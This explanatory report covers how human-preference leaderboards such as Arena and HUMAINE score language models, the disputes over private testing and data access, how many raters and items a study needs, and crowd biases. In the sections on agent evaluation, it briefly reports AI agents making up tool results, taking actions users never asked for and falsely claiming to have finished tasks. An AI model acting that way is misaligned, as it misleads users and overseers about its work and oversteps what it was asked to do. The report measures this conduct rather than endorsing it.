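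The formula doesn't handle ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). If model A wins 60 battles against model B, loses 20 and ties 20, this gives A a win rate of 70% and a lead of 147 points. Leaving out the ties would give A 75% and a lead of 191 points.

Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 1,500 means nothing by itself, and Arena has to fix one model's score arbitrarily. Huang and colleagues report that it set Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, at 1,114.

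Arena calculates margins of error with the bootstrap method. It draws votes at random from the real data, allowing repeats, until it has a set of the same size. It then refits the scores, repeats this many times and reports the range that contains most of the results. For a model in evenly matched battles, the 95% margin is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 22 points for 1,000 votes and 7 for 10,000. This assumes that the votes are independent, which isn't quite true if some people vote hundreds of times.

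IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the ranking, shows how close the top places can be. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points (±5) from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1,505 (±4) from 72,099 votes. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of battles, and IT之家 treats gaps within the margin of error as ties. The top ten all had at least 1,492 points, so under the formula the leader has at most about a 52% chance of beating the tenth-place model.

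Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Claude Opus 4.6. Both may have answered most visitors' prompts well, so the tiny gap between their crowd-vote scores doesn't show that they were equally capable. A company with harder prompts could find a much larger difference.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type (see the section on systematic mistakes). A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making its answers wordier. In 2024 Arena introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and formatting between the two answers.

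The software estimates the effects of these features together with the models' scores. It can separate the two because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the software attributes some of its wins to length.

Suppose model A beats model B 57% of the time, a lead of 49 points, but its answers are usually twice as long. If doubling the length adds an estimated 30 points, A's adjusted lead is 19 points. With that lead, A should win about 53% of battles in which the two answers have the same length and formatting.

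The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out, and the adjustment can't separate useful detail from padding. It also corrects only for the features it measures, so a developer could still gain votes with flattery, a confident tone or emojis.

### What one score leaves out

One score per model can't show that majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 votes to 40. Each model wins 100 of its 200 battles, so all three get the same score.

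The scores also depend on how often each pair of models meets. If A and B have 1,000 battles while the other pairs still have 100 each, A finishes about 60 points above B, with C halfway between them. Each pair still splits its votes 60 to 40, and C still beats A. The website can therefore change a ranking by changing only its matchmaking.

A single score also hides groups with opposite tastes. If half the voters prefer A by 80 to 20 and the other half prefer B by 80 to 20, A and B get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart. If the first group then grows to 60% of voters, A moves 42 points ahead. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds that groups in Arena's data often have opposite preferences between models. A maximal lottery is a voting method that can give several options a probability of winning instead of naming one winner. In the three-model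 cycle above, each model would have a one-third chance of winning.

Arena's voters are self-selected visitors, not a sample chosen to represent a population. They decide what to ask and can vote after one short exchange. Huang and colleagues note that the most common topics include poetry and film recommendations, where differences in taste may matter more than differences between good models.

Some prompts have right answers that a voter may not know. Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers judge badly, and the 52% partly reflects its own preferences. But the example still shows that an answer with made-up facts can win, so a high score is weak evidence of accuracy.

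### A recruited panel

HUMAINE is a ranking run by the recruitment platform Prolific, which controls who takes part. In the study, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Prolific recruited them in 22 overlapping groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, and paid them the equivalent of £9 an hour.

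As in Arena, participants chose their own topic and talked to two unnamed models at once. But they had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. A language model checked for one-word or copied messages, and fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed for receiving three warnings. The software paired models whose battles were hardest to predict, because those battles provide the most information.

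Afterwards, participants chose a winner or a tie on five criteria: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall result. Petrova and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that predicts ties as a separate outcome. It gives each AI model a general score plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. The researchers then weighted the groups to match the census (see the section on who the raters are).

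Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best on the overall question. Age changed the order most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth.

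Some of that movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But each of the 22 groups made a similar number of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636, so noise alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity. A company with mostly older customers could reasonably choose a different model from one with mostly younger customers, and an overall score wouldn't show this.

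The separate questions also suggest that a model can win many battles on the overall vote without anyone having tested its safety. Participants declared a tie 10% of the time on the overall result but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, probably because most conversations on topics of their choice gave both models little opportunity to behave unsafely.

HUMAINE draws only on people who joined Prolific, and someone paid to think of a topic may ask different questions from someone with a real problem to solve. Prolific also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to recruited participants. HUMAINE's design is better for measuring what a defined population prefers, while Arena collects many more prompts from people who came to the site for their own reasons.

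### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in Arena, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version and changed its rules.

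Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that such entries were part of a wider practice. They combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models, including battles they had collected from the site to identify unreleased models. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, plus 16 more on Arena's image-understanding ranking. They also found 10 private models from Google between January and March, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

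A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. Each score contains some random error, and the highest of several scores is more likely to have a positive error than a negative one. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The two figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions should increase the gain.

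Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 would be about 14 points too high on average.

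The much larger gains that Singh and colleagues report require real differences between the versions. The winning version is then the one voters like best, and new votes won't remove most of its lead. Arena considers this a benefit, because developers learn which of their models people prefer. Singh and colleagues consider it an unfair advantage for companies that can test many versions. They also think it gives those companies a reason to design models for Arena's voters rather than for general quality.

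The researchers also ran a small experiment on the site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who could enter two copies and publish only the higher score would have gained four places by chance.

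New votes shrink the effect of luck, which Arena said falls to zero as they arrive. But if the early votes stay in the data, a score based on 3,000 old votes and 3,000 new ones still has about half of its original error. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was secret. Arena pointed to a March 2024 policy in which LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, wrote that it worked with open-source and commercial developers on "preview testing" of their latest models. The policy disclosed the testing, but not that a company could try dozens of versions. Arena later promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. Willison criticised Arena's first reply for not addressing the main problem, that companies could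 publish only their best score.

### Unequal access to votes

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data through its models' battles, and Google 19.2%. A single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that large laboratories often have several such models.

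Arena and Singh and colleagues appear to disagree about how much of the data open models received, mostly because they define "open" differently. Arena objected to a claim that the share was only 8.8% and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. They give another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download but whose training data or code may be private. The two shares total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

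The data is useful for training as well as ranking. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would rise in the real ranking. More direct evidence came in October 2026, when Arena (2026) announced that training on 5 million of its votes had lifted an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in its live ranking. People may really prefer the new pictures, but the result also shows how much a company can gain from access to the votes.

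Retired models also weaken the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts and opponents. If newer visitors ask harder questions, the Bradley-Terry model still compares old and new scores as though they came from the same kind of battle. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

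Arena's rules have become stricter since the Llama 4 episode. Under the policy of 30 April 2026, Arena (2026) requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model submitted for early testing is identical to the one it will release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that developers must keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. A developer can follow these rules and still choose which model to release from many private candidates.

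### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models' scores. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed. On a public Arena data set with 57,477 votes, removing two votes changed the top model.

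In those two battles, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Because the Bradley-Terry model gives a leader a low probability of losing to a very weak opponent, such a loss lowers the leader's score almost twice as much as a loss to an equal. Without the two losses, this version moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. An AI judge called the two votes atypical, but the voters may just have had unusual tastes.

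The table shows the smallest number of votes or games that the researchers found they could remove to change first place.

| Data | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena for web design | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena for search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
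| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, rated by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball result shows that a few results can change the leader whenever the top two competitors are nearly tied, even without crowd voting. MT-bench compared only six models, on 80 questions designed to separate them, so its leader had a clearer advantage. The researchers deliberately searched for the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two votes at random would almost never matter. Their result is a good reason not to treat first place as meaningful when the lead is tiny, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking is unreliable.

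Small leads also make manipulation easier. Huang and colleagues describe earlier research in which a few hundred false votes, out of 1.7 million, changed the top positions. Other researchers found that hiding the models' names gives only partial protection, because an attacker can often work out which model wrote an answer. Possible defences include requiring voters to log in, limiting how often they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns. Indifferent voters can also distort the ranking. In another study, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

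### Who pays for the ranking

Visitors use Arena for free. In September 2025, LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users, to AI laboratories, other businesses and software developers (LMArena, 2025). Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service's annualised revenue, or recent income projected over a year, had reached $100 million by June 2026. The chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur.

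Arena put its total at 82 million votes that month, while Constantin reports more than 10 million side-by-side evaluations. The two figures probably count different things. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena has a conflict of interest because some of the laboratories it ranks are also its customers. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, by Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, warns that even the appearance of favouritism could damage trust in the ranking. There is no evidence that Arena has sold a position. A more realistic risk is that it could favour customers in smaller decisions, such as how many private versions they may test, how often their models appear, when it retires those models and how strictly it enforces its rules. Singh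 and colleagues criticised decisions of this kind before the paid service existed.

Arena also sells companies feedback that can help them do better in its ranking. When it announced an earlier round of investment, LMArena promised never to sacrifice community trust for commercial success. It has a financial reason to keep that promise, because its data would be worth less if people stopped believing the ranking. Outsiders could more easily check whether it does if Arena published every private test, as Singh and colleagues recommend, and listed which ranked companies are customers.

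A competitor could provide another check on Arena, but one competitor, Yupp, announced its closure on 31 March 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). Yupp was founded in 2024 and, like Arena, let people use several models for free and sold the resulting evaluations to laboratories. It had attracted 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, but not enough demand to continue.

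### From votes to completed tasks

Side-by-side voting suits short answers better than long jobs. An AI agent may spend an hour using tools to edit software or analyse accounts, and a user who sees two finished results may not notice an error in either. Arena has therefore replaced pairwise votes in its agent ranking with a method it calls causal tracing. Arena records each session and tracks whether the agent completed the task, what the user said about the work, whether the agent recovered from tool errors and whether it made up tool results.

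An agent has several parts, including the main model, any helper models and the software that connects them to tools. Arena assigns these parts at random so that one model doesn't look better because it got easier tasks. If tasks succeed 70% of the time with one model and 60% with the alternatives, the model's estimated contribution is 10 percentage points. Someone still has to define success and decide how much each measure counts, including the user's opinion, which is now one of several measures.

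In October 2026 Arena also added a ranking for alignment, how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) says the ranking covers actions the user never asked for, statements attributed to the wrong source and false claims to have finished a task. A visitor who believes such a claim may well vote for the model that made it. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary results, while Claude Fable, which had led the general ranking a month earlier, came ninth.

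## How many raters and how many items does a reliable result need?

Arena collects one vote on almost every prompt and relies on having a great many prompts. A developer who pays raters has to split a limited budget between more items and more ratings per item. Giving N items K ratings each takes N × K ratings, so 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items once or 100 items ten times.

### The variance of an average

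Suppose the developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's replies people find acceptable. The result depends on chance in two ways. Another sample of prompts might have been easier or harder, which is the item variance. Other people might have judged the same replies differently, which is the residual variance. If a different person gives every rating, the variance of the average is:

item variance / N + residual variance / (N × K)

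*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for a language model that answers each question several times, but the algebra is the same for several people judging one reply. The table uses an item variance of 0.10, a residual variance of 0.15 and 1,000 ratings.

| Ratings per item (K) | Items (N) | Variance | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00025 | ±3.1 points |
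| 2 | 500 | 0.00035 | ±3.7 points |
| 5 | 200 | 0.00065 | ±5.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00115 | ±6.6 points |

The residual term is 0.00015 in every row because the total number of ratings is fixed. Concentrating those ratings on fewer items increases the item term, so one rating per item is always best for estimating an average. With ten ratings per item, the developer would need 4,600 ratings to match the precision of the first row.

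Collecting several ratings per item makes sense when items are scarce or expensive. A developer with only 200 prompts can cut the variance from 0.00125 to 0.00065 by collecting five ratings on each instead of one, but more ratings can't bring it below 0.0005. Miller advises stopping once the residual variance divided by K, the number of ratings per item, is much smaller than the item variance. If preparing an item costs six times as much as a rating, the cheapest design has √(6 × 0.15 / 0.10), or three, ratings per item.

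Single ratings also make careless raters harder to catch, because nobody else has judged the same items. *GENIE* (Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021), a system for evaluating generated text, therefore relied on gold questions, which have known answers. It removed five of 88 raters in one translation study. In earlier trials, a few careless raters had done up to half of the work.

### When the same raters judge everything

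If the same R raters judge every item, a strict rater lowers every item's score. This adds a third term to the variance, rater variance / R. Suppose raters' personal pass rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, a variance of 0.01. With ten raters and 100 items, the total variance rises from 0.00115 to 0.00215. Even with a million items, it would stay above 0.001, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points.

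Strictness matters less when the developer compares two systems, because a rater who is strict with both lowers both scores equally. But raters can also prefer different systems, and adding items won't average out that difference either.

In the benchmark from *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. Under the usual test, which averages the three ratings and treats only the sentences as a random sample, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When the researchers also treated the raters as a random sample, no pair did. Leaving out one rater changed the top-ranked model in two of the three possible cases.

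The usual test shows which models these three people preferred. A developer who wants to know what other Bangla speakers would prefer needs the second test, and three raters provide very little data for it.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that 27 raters would give the ranking a reliability of 0.8, a conventional target, and that with only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. More than 27 raters are probably needed, because the calculation appears to treat the observed gaps between the models as real. Differences in which models the raters prefer could have produced gaps that large even if the models were equally good.

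The same limit applies when language models do the judging. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 verdicts from AI judges. On the MT-Bench question set, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77, and one judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions. The limit nearly disappeared when the judges compared two answers instead of scoring each separately. If people behave similarly, changing the question format could save more money than recruiting a larger panel.

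### When the split on each item matters

One rating per item can fail completely if the developer is measuring how well a system predicts the vote distribution. Suppose 60% of people would call each reply in a test rude. System A predicts 60% every time, and system B predicts 75%. The developer scores each system by the average distance between its predictions and the share of the panel that said "rude".

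| Ratings per item | A's average error | B's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Everyone | 0.00 | 0.15 |

With one rating per item, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, so the more extreme prediction scores better. B therefore scores higher than A even though A is exactly right, and adding items only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

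Some measures avoid this reversal. If the developer squares each error before averaging, a small panel adds the same amount to both systems' scores on average. A then beats B by 0.24 to 0.26, even with one rating per item. The best number of ratings therefore depends on how the developer calculates the error and on whether the vote distribution matters.

### The dispute over items and ratings

Several experiments found it better to collect one rating on each of many items than several ratings on each of fewer items. Khashabi and colleagues had three people rate each of 360 answers to science questions, on each of three days. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and found that scores varied less with one rating on each of many answers than with three ratings on a third as many. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative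 Model Comparisons*, also found that assigning one random rater to each task identified the better of two systems with the least work.

The most detailed evidence for rating more items, rather than rating each item more times, comes from machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had 13 professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators checking each document. They simulated pairs of studies from this data and measured how often every significant difference between systems in the first study had the same direction in the second. Rating a set of documents once gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

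Having one translator judge every system's version of a document made the English–German rankings about twice as likely to repeat as assigning versions without restriction, and it required no extra ratings.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about ratings per item. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings and used them to generate artificial verdicts for a human panel and two systems, one slightly worse than the other. For each item, they compared each system's average response with the panel's. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to tell from the average error which system was worse. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could help.

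However, when they only counted the items on which each system came closer to the panel, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item, because a small change in an item's average often doesn't change which system wins that item.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to categorical verdicts. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's most common answer matches the panel's. Total variation is half the Manhattan distance between their full vote distributions. The table gives the smallest budget they tried that revealed a significant difference, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

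| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3CODE comments | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, five answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, twelve answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item usually worked best, as in the translation study. The exception had twelve possible answers, and a few ratings may not show which of them is the most common. In artificial data with one category more common than the rest, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy was one with two possible answers, ten with five and 80 with twelve.

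The figures for total variation are hard to use as advice because they involve so few items. A budget of 1,000 with 120 ratings per item covers only eight comments, and the last row covers a single tweet. That can be enough in a simulation that makes one system worse in much the same way on every item, but a real system might do well on those eight comments and badly on others.

The advice also depends on how the researchers define the best result. The table shows the design with the lowest p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the systems were equally good. The margin of error for total variation, at the same budgets, was smallest with five to eight ratings per item in the first four data sets and with one rating per item in the fifth. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) tell developers that they often need more than ten raters per item.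 That is reasonable for studying the range of opinion, but these results don't support it as a general minimum.

Much of the conflict comes from measuring different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average quality, for which the variance formula favours more items. Homan and colleagues needed an accurate average for every item. The raters also differed, and professional translators with detailed guidelines may need less cross-checking than a crowd judging offensiveness. Riley and colleagues tested only one and two ratings per item, so their data can't show what happens with 20.

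Estimating how a panel would vote doesn't always require a large panel. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few known verdicts predict the others on a panel. For one set of emotion labels, the first additional verdict on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by only 0.221. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items, and the advantage was significant in 14.

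### Keeping track of who gave each rating

The simulations by Homan and colleagues and in *Forest vs Tree* treat every rating as independent, although most raters judge many items. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues measured what this assumption hides. They used a multi-level bootstrap, which resamples both items and raters from real data:

1. Draw a set of items at random, allowing repeats, and draw raters to supply the human reference verdicts.
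2. Keep the same items but draw raters again. Their verdicts represent system A, which is therefore as good as a second human panel.
3. Draw verdicts for system B in the same way, then randomly alter a fixed share of them, such as 30%.
4. Score A and B against the reference verdicts, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.
5. Mix A's and B's verdicts at random and score them again, to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap.

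In the Stanford toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. One version of the bootstrap ignored this and drew ratings separately for each comment. The other drew whole batches and kept the same raters throughout each batch. Switching from the first version to the second raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500 with 30% of B's verdicts altered, and from 1,000 to 5,000 with 20% altered. One rating per comment was best in all four cases.

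If each rater judges a batch of 20 items, 500 single ratings come from only 25 people, and one unusually strict rater shifts 20 verdicts together. By a standard formula from survey research, batches of size m multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same batch. For batches of 20, a correlation of about 0.21 multiplies the required sample by five.

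The factor of five is approximate. The researchers tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from about two to ten times. Part of the increase may come from the sampling method, because drawing 20 comments with repeats from a batch of 20 yields only about 13 different comments on average, and a repeated comment adds little information. The requirement rose less for other measures, such as the average error in the vote shares, where it doubled from 500 to 1,000.

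The result was starker for the DICES conversations, which every rater had judged. With 20% of B's verdicts altered, 25,000 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy if the researchers ignored who had given each rating, but 50,000 were not enough when they drew the same raters for every conversation.

These results also weaken the claim that accuracy needs only one or two ratings per item. With 30% of B's verdicts altered and rater identity still ignored, the best number of ratings per item for accuracy was 40 in DICES and 100 in D3CODE, whereas *Forest vs Tree* found one and two. Both simulations used the same data and measure, but the newer one resampled real ratings instead of drawing from fitted distributions. The choice of measure therefore explains only part of the dispute.

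System A in these simulations is a second draw of human verdicts, and system B is the same with random errors. Neither is a real AI system, which would tend to fail repeatedly on particular kinds of item. The bootstrap also only resamples existing ratings. Each toxic comment had about five, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same few verdicts. The figures of 500 and 2,500 show that ignoring rater identity can make a study far too small, but they are not targets for other projects.

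### Sizing a study from a pilot

A developer can estimate the variances from a small pilot and then calculate what the full study needs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 questions from a multiple-choice test of language models to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the plan was to add the remaining 170 questions before trying other wordings of the prompt. This roughly halved the error.

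The developer first chooses the smallest difference that would change the decision, say 5 percentage points in the share of acceptable replies. In a pilot, ten raters could each judge the replies of systems A and B to the same 50 prompts. For each rater and prompt, the developer then subtracts the verdict on B's reply from the verdict on A's.

Using the same prompts for both systems removes variation that affects them equally. If their scores vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half, according to Miller's formula. (Miller's own worked example gives a third, which doesn't follow from it.)

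Next, the developer uses statistical software to divide the variance of these differences into parts due to prompts, raters and everything else. Suppose the results are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.20. If R raters share the work equally, and each prompt goes to one rater who judges both replies, the variance of the final difference is:

0.10 / N + 0.01 / R + 0.20 / N

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, the standard error (the square root of this variance) must be at most 0.05 / 2.8, or about 0.018. Anand's formula for the minimum detectable difference uses 1.96 instead of 2.8, but a study sized with 1.96 would miss a real 5-point difference about half the time.

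| Raters | Prompts needed | Prompts per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough | – |
| 50 | 2,520 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,370 | 14 |
| 200 | 1,120 | 6 |

Using 200 raters instead of 50 cuts the number of paid judgements by more than half, with only one rater per prompt in both cases. The number of raters and the number of ratings per item are separate choices, and here only the number of raters needs to be large.

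*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of planning, warns that a pilot's estimates are imprecise when it has few raters or other conditions to compare. With ten raters, the true rater variance could easily be half the estimate or three times the estimate. If it were 0.03 instead of 0.01, a study with 100 raters would need about 15,900 prompts, but one with 200 would need only about 1,780. It is therefore sensible to recruit more raters than the first calculation requires, in case the pilot underestimated the variance.

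If the developer wants to score systems against vote distributions, the pilot should instead collect many ratings on a few items, perhaps 50 ratings on each of 30 items. The developer can draw smaller panels from these ratings to find how many ratings per item the study needs before the systems' scores and order stop changing much, then spend the rest of the budget on more items.

Whatever the design, the developer should fix the number of ratings before looking at the results. Someone who keeps buying ratings until the difference is significant at the 5% level will find a difference between equally good systems far more than 5% of the time.

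## What do crowds systematically get wrong?

Asking more raters reduces random error but not a bias that the raters share. Suppose a chatbot's answers deserve an average of 3.0 for accuracy, but raters score them 0.3 points too high because the answers sound confident. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, ten raters give an average with a margin of error of about 0.6 points, and that range will usually include the correct 3.0. A thousand raters give an average close to 3.3 with a margin of about 0.06, so the range will exclude the correct score.

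Agreement coefficients measure only reliability, so they don't reveal systematic errors. To detect these errors, researchers need an independent source of correct answers, or versions of an output that differ mainly in the feature they suspect of misleading raters, such as tone.

### Fluent writing

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked 780 people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Guessing would be right half the time, and raters were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3. They tended to answer "human" and recognised only about 36% of the GPT-3 passages as machine-written, yet about half of their answers were "definitely" one or the other.

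The researchers analysed 150 of the raters' explanations. About 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned what the text said. GPT-3 rarely made the spelling mistakes that raters looked for. Raters also disagreed about whether some features, such as formal language, indicated a human or a machine author.

Brief training changed what raters looked at more than it improved their ability to tell GPT-3's text from human text. The best version gave them three practice passages with the answers explained. The share of raters' reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%, but accuracy reached only 55%, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant for stories, news or recipes separately. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and later models write more fluently, so whether a text seems human is now a poor guide to its quality.

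Raters can also miss faults in much weaker writing. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had GPT-2 write stories for 200 prompts, and the stories often wandered off the subject. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5. Other raters scored human-written stories for the same prompts, in three rounds on different days. The researchers then repeated the scoring with raters who saw the GPT-2 and human-written stories together, and with three English teachers.

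| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

A researcher who compared the ratings of GPT-2's stories with those the human stories received on their least favourable day would have concluded that the two were equally relevant. Many raters had hardly read the stories. Excluding everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds would have removed 42% of the ratings on average. Requiring a good approval record did little to exclude these raters, because requesters seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk raters had approval rates of at least 98%.

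### Anchoring and order

Raters scored GPT-2's stories 0.74 points lower for relevance when they saw a human-written story beside each one. This is an anchoring effect, in which people judge an item against what else they have just seen. Raters who read only GPT-2 stories may have started treating weak stories as normal. A developer therefore can't safely compare this year's average score with last year's if different panels saw different outputs.

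Much of the teachers' apparent advantage over the crowd may have come from having other stories to compare with, rather than from expertise. The teachers rated all 200 human-written stories a week before the GPT-2 stories, and said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Most of the crowd rated only one or two. When the crowd saw a human-written story and a GPT-2 story together, the gaps between their scores for the two were about two-thirds as large as the teachers'.

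The order of answers within a pair also matters. Suppose raters have no preference between two systems but choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time. If system A is always on the left, it wins 55% of the votes, and in a large enough study this lead will be statistically significant. Swapping the sides at random brings A's expected share back to 50%. But if only one rater judges each pair, position still affects the individual verdicts. A developer who needs a fair verdict on each pair should show each order to half the panel. Randomising can't remove a preference for long or confident answers, because those features stay with the answer wherever it appears.

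An earlier question can act as an anchor too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group gave chatbot answers an overall score, while another checked the answers for a list of errors before scoring them. The second group's overall scores followed the listed errors more closely. Checking for errors first is useful if the list contains what the developer cares about, but it makes the scores a poorer guide to what users would like without prompting.

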